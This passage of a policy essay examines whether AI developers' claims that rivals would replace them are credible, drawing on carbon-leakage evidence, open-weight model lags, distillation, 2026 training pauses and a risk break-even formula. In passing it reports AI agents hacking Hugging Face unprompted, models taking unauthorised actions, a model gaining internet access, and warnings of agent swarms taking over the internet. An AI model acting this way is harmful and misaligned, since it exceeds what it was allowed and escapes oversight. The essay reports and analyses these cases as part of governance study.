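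They also argue that believing there is a race can start one. If American officials speed up AI development because they expect China to, Chinese officials may see the extra investment as a threat and speed up too. A replacement claim can therefore raise the replacement rate. Carbon leakage has no close equivalent, because a German cement maker's warning that a Turkish rival might build a new kiln is not enough to make the rival build it.

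### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

If a developer sincerely believes that stopping alone is useless because rivals would carry on, it has a reason to want everyone to slow down together. In a statement signed in July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

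On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It still contains a replacement claim, that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" or deprives humanity of the benefits. But Amodei also wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Besides the acceleration since the summer, Amodei cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. The essay proposed three steps:

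- Developers would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed to this whether or not others did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements not to compete. Amodei therefore asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

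Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days later he said OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before starting work. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

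On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They want triple damages and a court order, but do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

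The plaintiffs also don't object to a company slowing down on its own. If they win, the law will allow only this kind of restraint, which developers say achieves little. The plaintiffs' own case depends on a fairly low replacement rate for the four companies as a group, because subscribers would lose very little if other developers quickly offered equally good models.

The calls for a slowdown are some evidence that the developers' leaders believe what they say about competition. A company that used the replacement claim only to avoid restrictions would have no reason to propose them for the whole industry. However, a joint slowdown could also benefit the leading company by making it less likely to lose its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote the essay. Amodei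 wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The steelmakers that supported a high carbon price in 2026 had a similar mix of motives, since the price would hurt their dirtier rivals more.

Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The request also committed the companies to very little, because they were unlikely to get an exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had said at a recent hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and asked why the industry's leaders wanted rules that could bankrupt them.

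Statements are easy to make here, as they were in the leakage debate, but Anthropic has since done more. Amodei says it has begun working with embedded evaluators. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that at the end of November the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Pausing releases delays revenue, so it is a more convincing sign of sincerity than an essay. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

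### How the incentives compare

| Claim | Main audience | What the speaker gains | What a false claim costs the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plant will relocate | Governments | Free allowances | Very little |
| Someone worse would build AI | Backers, recruits and the speaker's own conscience | Money, staff and a justification for the work | Staff may leave if they stop believing it |
| Stopping alone is useless | Staff, customers and the public | Freedom to keep training and releasing models | Some damage to reputation |
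| Rules would help China or drive developers away | Politicians | Lighter rules | Very little |
| Everyone should slow down together | Governments and rivals | Less pressure to race, and perhaps a safer lead | Lost revenue if governments agree, and possible lawsuits |

The relocation warning and the warning about China are the closest match. In both cases, a company tells a politician that a rule will backfire, and loses almost nothing if it is wrong. The gains are harder to compare, because a steelmaker can calculate its gain by multiplying its free allowances by the carbon price, while an AI developer's gain depends on which rule it avoids and how much that rule would have cost.

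Governments also depend less on AI developers for information, because they can study a developer's competitors directly. They can test the competitors' models, count their chips and ask about their plans. Governments will find it hardest to discover how much those competitors depend on copying the developer.

Developers have an incentive to tell investors the opposite, that they are hard to replace, because a company would struggle to charge much for its best model if rivals could match it within weeks. A developer could tell investors this and tell a regulator that others would replace it, and both claims could be true if they refer to different periods. A six-month lead may earn a great deal of money but make little difference to which systems exist ten years later. If both claims refer to the same period, one must be wrong, and companies that sell shares to the public can face legal penalties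 for misleading investors.

A more important difference is that many developers have to convince themselves. A cement executive can overstate the risk of relocation while knowing that the plant will stay. But someone who builds AI despite thinking it could kill everyone badly needs the replacement claim to be true, and so may sincerely accept weak evidence for it.

In September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman about who should control the company. They admitted that during the negotiations they had let the idea of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed the question of control because they thought their shares were good enough. They were discussing control of OpenAI, not whether others would replace it, but their email shows that money can affect the judgement of people who sincerely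 worry about what powerful AI might do.

The replacement claim may be true even though AI developers gain from making it. Altman had something to gain in 2015 from telling Musk that others would develop AI, but Google was already developing it.

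## What happened when AI developers held back or rules were passed

No leading AI developer has stopped work long enough to show what others would do in its absence. The closest cases are two models that OpenAI and Anthropic built but withheld from the public. In both cases, somebody else had a similar model within months. Companies that warned they might leave over new rules mostly stayed, though the rules that took effect were milder than the ones they had warned about.

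### What would count as a test

Testing a replacement claim requires a prediction made in advance, a case where a developer held back or a government restrained it, and a measure of what others then did, which is the most difficult of the three.

Suppose a developer releases a model at the start of January and a rival matches it at the start of July. It is tempting to conclude that the world would have had the same capability from July even if the developer had abstained. But July is when the rival arrived in a world where the developer went ahead. If the developer had abstained, the rival might have arrived at a different time:

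| Why the rival caught up | Arrival if the leader had abstained | Replacement rate over one year |
|---|---|---|
| It was working on the same thing independently | July | 50% |
| It copied the leader | October | 25% |
| It was already close, and would have hurried to win the leader's customers | May | 67% |

The last row is the only one in which anyone does more because the leader did less, which is what leakage means for carbon. In the first row, the rival releases the same model on the same day whether or not the leader abstains. The leader can fairly say that the capability was coming, but the rival does nothing extra in response, and abstaining would still have delayed the capability by six months.

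Withholding a finished model is also a weaker test than never building it, because rivals know that the model is possible and may know roughly how it works.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It acknowledged that other researchers had the technical ability to reproduce and publish its results. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

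OpenAI's warning came true within about six months. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model the same size as the full GPT-2. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of GPT-2 is the clearest case of others acting because a developer held back, since few people would spend $50,000 copying a model that OpenAI was giving away. But they worked from OpenAI's published description, so they replaced only the model's release and not the research behind it. The case is also a poor guide to the present because a leading model now costs far more than two researchers could raise.

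### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to a few dozen organisations so that they could fix their own software, and said it did not plan a general release. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", but it gave no date, so the prediction is hard to prove wrong.

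Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would take "something like six months" to catch up in finding bugs, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Six months from that estimate would be about October.

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview much sooner. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. No model had completed it before Mythos Preview.

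The gap looked wider when testers used a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI found that this version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that the version Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that people who saw little difference between the two models were often looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

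OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in three weeks in response to Anthropic's announcement, so most of its capability was coming anyway. If the earlier trend had continued, the leading models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview around November, though the margin of error runs from 3 to 13 months after April. But Anthropic's earlier models helped set that trend, so it doesn't show how fast the industry would have advanced without Anthropic.

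Anthropic's restraint was also short. On 28 May it said it would widely release models with similar cyber capabilities within weeks, because it had made "swift progress" on safeguards (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026)). Nobody can observe what rivals would have done if Anthropic had held back for a year.

Even a short head start can be useful. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, recorded serious software flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise probably came from extra spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget.

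### The Chinese open-weight models

In May, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. About ten weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. In Moonshot's own published results, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

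Government testers at AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a larger gap in cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in 10 attempts, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement. No model before Mythos Preview had completed it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tests of turning a known flaw into a working attack, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

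Amodei's estimate was therefore more accurate than the benchmark headlines suggested. In October, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the model's cyber capabilities 6 to 7 months behind those of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers.

Stamos's forecast is harder to score. Anthropic's announcement came six to seven months before mid-October, so six months looks about right. But Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws, while Stamos was talking about finding them, and there is no good benchmark for that. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, open models may have had less catching up to do in finding flaws than Stamos thought.

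### How long followers take

Other estimates of the lag differ because the testers measured different things. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers cyber, software, science and mathematics, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
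| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models overall, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models overall, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models overall, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open and closed models on cyber, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models on cyber, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
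| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and US models | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures support the developers' claim that others are close behind, though they probably make followers look somewhat closer than they are. Developers can tune models to do well on public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that such benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a measured lag of 4 months would really be nearly 8 months.

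CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that suspicion. On a public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The estimates also measure only past gaps. When a June model matches one from February, testers learn how long ago the leaders reached that level, but not how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level. AISI warns that its estimate of 4–7 months does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

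A steady lag also has two possible explanations. Followers may advance at the leaders' speed because they have similar talent and growing computing power of their own, in which case they would soon overtake a leader that stopped. Or they may keep pace by copying the leaders, in which case they would slow down when the leaders did. The data could distinguish between these explanations only if the leaders stopped for a while, which they have not done.

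### Distillation

There is good evidence that followers depend on leaders to some extent. One way is through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's figures of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

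Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference. The leaders have an advantage in inventing better methods because they have more computing power for experiments and can pay researchers more. The smaller developer can copy the leaders' ideas, but they can copy its ideas too. Distillation favours the smaller developer more clearly. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can reduce the computing power needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

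The evidence for that estimate is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 32 billion parameters, which scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97% for R1, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1.

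Suppose distillation triples a follower's effective computing power, and the leaders' effective computing power grows tenfold every year. Without distillation, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' effective computing power would be a year behind. With distillation, it would have three tenths and be about six months behind. Someone who concludes from the six-month lag that the leaders are easy to replace overlooks that the follower got that close partly by using the leaders' own work.

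How much this matters depends on which developers hold back. If Anthropic alone withdrew its models, Moonshot could distil OpenAI's instead. If all the leaders stopped, followers could still distil the existing models, but that would mainly help them catch up. To go further, they would have to do much more of the expensive research themselves.

Followers can also learn from a leader without seeing its outputs, as DeepSeek probably did from o1. Epoch AI gives another example, AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information about how it worked.

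Withholding a model should make distillation harder, which may partly explain why Kimi K3 did better on general benchmarks than on cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for the weak cyber results. The public versions of the leading American models block much cyberattack work, so a developer that trained on their outputs would see few examples of it. If this is right, restraint by the leaders slows their followers in the areas they restrict. But one model is weak evidence, and Moonshot may simply have given cyberattacks a low priority.

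### The training pauses of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company slowed work on Astra, its next model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published.

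Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, announced on 31 August that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anyone who believes that stopping alone is useless would have expected it to carry on. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, some people in the industry credited the pause to the open letter in which AI company employees had called for a way to slow development.

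Anthropic had enough reason of its own to pause, so it would be a mistake to count this as one company following another's restraint. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes unauthorised actions by Anthropic's own models that came to light on 30 July and 4 August. The pause had lasted several weeks, so it may well have begun before OpenAI published its statement. Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, well before the letter.

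The pauses were also too short to have a measurable effect on how far behind rivals were. Neither company stopped completely, but even a complete two-week stop would only cut a rival's lag from four months to three and a half, if the rival kept up its pace. AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, a range six times as wide as that change.

OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests (tests of whether it behaves as intended), and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI replaced the shelved model itself within weeks, so this case is little evidence of what rivals would do. Anthropic's pause on releasing advanced models began at the end of November and is too recent to judge.

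The changes OpenAI made during the August pause could eventually provide a better test, because they place a lasting burden on the company. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run. If rivals do without such monitoring and pull ahead over the next year or two, that will be some evidence for the developers' warnings about acting alone.

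### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He was worried that the draft could class OpenAI's general-purpose models as high-risk. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and OpenAI stayed in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Meta refused to sign but also stayed.

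OpenAI's threat does not count as a failed prediction, though, because the final Act did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk. Nobody can check what OpenAI would have done under the rule it objected to, just as nobody can check what cement makers would have done under full auctioning.

Carrying out the threat would also have meant giving up customers, which is expensive. A cement maker could escape the carbon price by moving its kiln to Turkey and shipping cement back, but an AI developer that leaves the EU must still follow the Act if it wants to sell there. Companies can more cheaply hold back particular products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next Llama models that handle images as well as text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. European users did lose something, though Meta's complaint was largely about data protection law.

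California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so OpenAI's warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state was never tested. A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. Few people had claimed that light rules would drive developers away, and this is evidence that they don't.

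None of these cases shows whether rules helped China. To show that they did, a researcher would need to find that a rule slowed American developers and that Chinese developers gained as a result. Estimates of China's lag vary too much to reveal such an effect, and the rules are too recent.

### Nvidia and Huawei

Suppliers to the AI industry also make replacement claims. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. That June its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had a great deal of money at stake, predicted that if American companies stayed out of China, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei "has got China covered".

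In the same month, a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The official had the opposite interest, since the department enforces the controls.

In April 2026 Epoch AI still described Chinese developers as short of computing power, which it blamed on the export controls and China's lag in making its own chips. It thought the gap between American and Chinese AI capabilities was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, had said the gap might be widening. If Huawei had been able to supply the chips China needed, Chinese developers should not have been so short of computing power.

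Some of the difference is unrelated to chips, however. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, but Z.ai's revenue that year was $105 million, according to CAISI. Z.ai could not easily have matched Anthropic's spending even if Nvidia had been free to sell it any of its chips.

Some evidence also supports Huang. Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap in computing power between the two countries has not changed much, which suggests that Chinese developers found other supplies. But those supplies can include chips that they smuggle or rent through cloud companies. When those chips are Nvidia's, Nvidia's lost sales are in effect replaced by its own chips rather than a competitor's.

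This case is also confounded. The US government decided in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and the Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. China had also been trying to make its own advanced chips since before the controls, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened without them. The controls may have sped up that growth by guaranteeing Huawei customers, but no one has a reliable estimate of how much.

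On this evidence, Huang's claim was too strong for 2025 and 2026. It could still prove right over a longer period if Huawei's output grows enough.

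## How much to discount a replacement claim

Nobody has measured a replacement rate for AI, so anyone judging a developer's claim has to start from the developer's own figure or a guess. They can still work out how wrong that figure would have to be to change the conclusion. If the developer is much safer than its rivals, even a large exaggeration may not change it.

### The break-even rate

Let *h* be the risk from a developer's activity, *k* the risk if rivals carried out all of the same activity, and *r* the replacement rate. If the developer goes ahead, the world bears a risk of *h*. If it abstains, the world bears *r* × *k*. Counting replacement alone:

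change in risk from the developer's presence = h − (r × k)

The developer's presence lowers total risk only if *r* is greater than *h*/*k*.

If *k* is 1 and a developer's work is 30% less risky than its rivals' would be, *h* is 0.7 and the break-even replacement rate is 70%. If the developer correctly claims that others would replace 95% of its work, its presence lowers total risk by 0.25 (0.7 − 0.95 = −0.25). If the true rate is 50%, its presence raises total risk by 0.2 (0.7 − 0.5).

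A developer with an *h* of 0.2 breaks even at 20% replacement. Correcting its claim from 95% to 50% makes its contribution to safety much smaller but still positive.

| Developer's risk (h), with k = 1 | Break-even rate | Change in risk if r is 95% | Change in risk if r is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | −0.75 | −0.30 |
| 0.7 | 70% | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| 1 | 100% | +0.05 | +0.50 |

The last row describes a developer that is no safer than its rivals. Such a developer adds risk at any replacement rate below 100%, so the claim that "others would build it anyway" is never enough to justify its work.

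Developers also have an incentive to understate *h*. Suppose a developer claims an *h* of 0.7 and a replacement rate of 95%, when the true figures are 0.85 and 80%. If only one of the figures is corrected, the developer's presence still appears to reduce risk by 0.1, but correcting both shows that it adds 0.05. A sceptic who checks only the replacement rate could therefore wrongly conclude that the developer reduces risk.

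The 95% and 50% in the table can also describe the same rival. If a rival would arrive six months after the developer, the replacement rate is 50% over one year and 95% over ten. For a developer with an *h* of 0.7, the break-even period is 20 months if risk builds up evenly over time. Anyone mainly worried about the next year should therefore want this developer to abstain, while anyone thinking about the next decade should want it to go ahead. A replacement claim needs to specify a time period before it can be used in the formula.

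### What the formula leaves out

A developer can also affect its rivals while it operates. Its products may speed them up, which adds risk, and its published safety research may make their systems safer. These effects can easily be as large as the ones in the table. At a replacement rate of 95%, the developer with an *h* of 0.7 lowers risk by 0.25, but if it also speeds up its rivals enough to add 0.3, total risk rises by 0.05. At a rate of 50%, the same developer adds 0.2, but if its safety research lowers the risk from rivals by 0.25, total risk falls by 0.05.

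Amodei's case for Anthropic relies on these wider effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads others both to improve their safety practices and to race to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's own practices are "woefully inadequate". Both accept that a company can influence its rivals' safety practices without being in the lead, though Amodei thinks the effect is weaker. If so, staying slightly behind might keep much of the benefit and avoid some of the acceleration. A comparison between building and not building would leave out that option.

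Anthropic's political influence could reduce risk if it promotes rules like those in Amodei's November essay, but increase risk if it promotes rules like those in an earlier leaked bill that it drafted. The essay proposes a federal law with risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself, which would let states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with leaving states that freedom, and had criticised the leaked bill for overriding so much state law.

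The formula also applies to only one developer at a time. Suppose three developers each have an *h* of 0.7, and the other two would replace 95% of the work of any one that left. Each can correctly claim that its presence lowers risk by 0.25. But if all three stopped and outsiders could replace only 30% of their combined work, total risk would fall by 1.2 (2.1 minus 0.9). So even if all three replacement claims are correct, they are not a reason to reject an agreement that covers all three companies.

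### Why carbon can't supply the discount

It is tempting to take the ratio of measured leakage to forecast leakage and apply it to AI. The result depends almost entirely on which carbon figures go into the ratio:

| Carbon comparison | Forecast | Measured | What a claimed 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in goods (top of the range in Grubb and colleagues; Misch and Wingender's figure for 14 EU countries and the UK) | 15% | 15% | 95% |
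| Average forecast (Chen and colleagues) and average sector (Hemmerlé and colleagues) | 27% | 14% | 49% |
| Cement forecast (Ponssard and Walker) and cement and steel plants (Teusch and colleagues) | 70% | 13% | 18% |

The first ratio does not change the claim. The second reverses the conclusion for the developer with an *h* of 0.7, and the third narrowly reverses it even for the developer with an *h* of 0.2.

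None of these ratios measures how much interested parties exaggerate. Part of the gap for cement arose because plants received free allowances, which the forecasters had assumed they would not. Martin and colleagues cite early simulations of the EU ETS that predicted lower output in most manufacturing industries, but no damage to profits if firms got their allowances free. Primary aluminium was an exception because smelters would pay more for electricity. Studies of the first years of the ETS, when allowances were free, likewise found no strong harm to industrial firms on the whole, so the simulations' forecasts need little or no discount.

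Another part of the gap comes from the choice of model. Martin and colleagues also cite forecasts of 5% to 35% leakage for the Kyoto Protocol, a sevenfold range that has nothing to do with lobbying. Academics wrote most of the published forecasts. The cement industry's own warnings would better show how much industry exaggerates, but they can't be checked because the EU never adopted the policy they warned about.

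Even a reliable estimate of how much cement makers exaggerate wouldn't apply to AI replacement claims, because it might not apply to another environmental policy. Martin and colleagues report no evidence that a British energy tax, the Climate Change Levy, led firms to cut output or close plants. They also cite research suggesting that strict environmental rules influence where companies in some industries invest, so warnings about relocation deserve different discounts in the two cases.

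The carbon record justifies checking replacement claims and suggests how. Martin and colleagues checked managers' answers against other evidence. Researchers could likewise ask engineers at several AI companies how long it would take to match a particular model, then compare the answers with each company's computing budget and past delays.

### What would make a claim more credible

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their calls for a slower pace were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. But a developer that sincerely believes rivals would take its place has as much reason to refuse as one that only pretends to believe this. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani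 and Chan, 2026) notes that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on collaboration and, to an extent, on regulation. A developer would make such proposals whether it was sincere or pretending.

A better test is whether a developer will make a promise that is easy for a sincere developer to keep and hard for an insincere one. A pledge to stop if rivals stop comes close. If no rivals were left to take over, the replacement rate would be zero, so a developer that builds only because others would do so anyway would have no reason to continue. A developer that builds for the money would lose that money by stopping. Refusing the pledge would show that replacement is not a developer's whole case, but it would not prove that the developer is lying, since it may have other reasons to build. Amodei, for example, also cites AI's benefits and says Anthropic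 would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The expected cost of such a pledge depends on its trigger. Suppose stopping would cost a company $10 billion. If the pledge applies only when every rival stops, and the company sees a 1% chance of that, its expected cost is $100 million. If the pledge applies as soon as its two closest rivals stop, and the company sees a 20% chance of that, the expected cost is $2 billion. A pledge with the narrower trigger is more convincing, but the company must accept that more distant rivals will carry on.

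Anthropic's safety policy contains weaker promises. For instance, if a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay its models. Anthropic can also change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting a trust that oversees its mission, and has issued five versions since February. Most of the later changes were small, but a pledge that a company can rewrite is still worth less than a law or a contract with a penalty.

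Companies have also made larger sacrifices. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its choice forced by circumstances. These sacrifices are evidence that the companies take safety seriously, but they don't show that the replacement rate is high. A company that holds back alone may even doubt that rivals would quickly supply what it withholds.

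Estimates of the rate itself from people with no stake in the answer would help more. Karpf, who objects to letting the industry police itself, points out that Anthropic has been boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Anthropic's policy does provide for outside experts to review its risk reports and publish their disagreements. Their reviews are a check on *h*, but the policy's list of review topics does not include how soon competitors would replace the company.

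Amodei wants to embed outside evaluators in every leading developer, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A team working inside several companies could get closer to an answer by comparing models before release and seeing whether a rival was ahead of schedule or waiting to copy. The companies would have to let the team publish at least a rough estimate of the gap between their models, which they might resist. The team would still have to guess how rivals would react if one company stopped.

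Developers could also record their predictions in advance. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. A replacement claim could be at least as specific. A company that withholds a model could name a test, a score and a date, and give the probability that a rival will reach that score by then. If it gave 90% on ten occasions and rivals met the deadline on five, readers would know to discount its next claim. It should separately predict what would happen if it released the model, because a release gives rivals something to copy. Only one prediction in each pair could be checked, but over many models the difference between the two sets of results would give some idea of how much followers depend on the leader.

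Governments can avoid some of the guesswork by basing permission or fees on verified risk. If a developer justifies building by claiming to be safer than its rivals, a regulator could let it continue only while outside auditors agree, or charge it a fee that rises with its measured risk. A developer that claimed an *h* of 0.2 but was measured at 0.7 would pay the fee for 0.7. The regulator would not need to know the replacement rate to set the fee, but would still need a rough estimate to judge whether driving a developer out would make things worse.

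Liability is a cruder version of the same idea, because companies pay only after they cause harm. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep it alongside regulation, and neither thinks it is enough alone. These approaches all depend on auditors being able to measure risk, and Anthropic's policy warns that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

### Dismissing a true claim

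A government that rejects every replacement claim will sometimes increase the risk it wants to reduce. If the true replacement rate is 95%, forcing out the developer with an *h* of 0.7 raises total risk by 0.25. If the true rate is 50%, letting it stay raises total risk by 0.2. The two mistakes are about equally bad, so suspicion alone is not enough reason to reject a claim. If those are the only two possible rates, the developer's presence lowers expected risk when the probability of the 95% rate is above 44%.

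The same problem affects plans for a joint slowdown. Amodei warns that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He also argues, in a passage that Mowshowitz summarises and endorses, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

The warning and the reassurance can both be true of a short delay, but in September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Epoch AI estimates that the American lead averages only seven months. If Chinese developers would keep up their pace without American models to copy, democracies could not safely slow down for a year or two, and a government that dismissed the warning would lose the lead. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, they would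 slow down too, and a government that believed the warning would give up time for safety research that it could have had at little risk.
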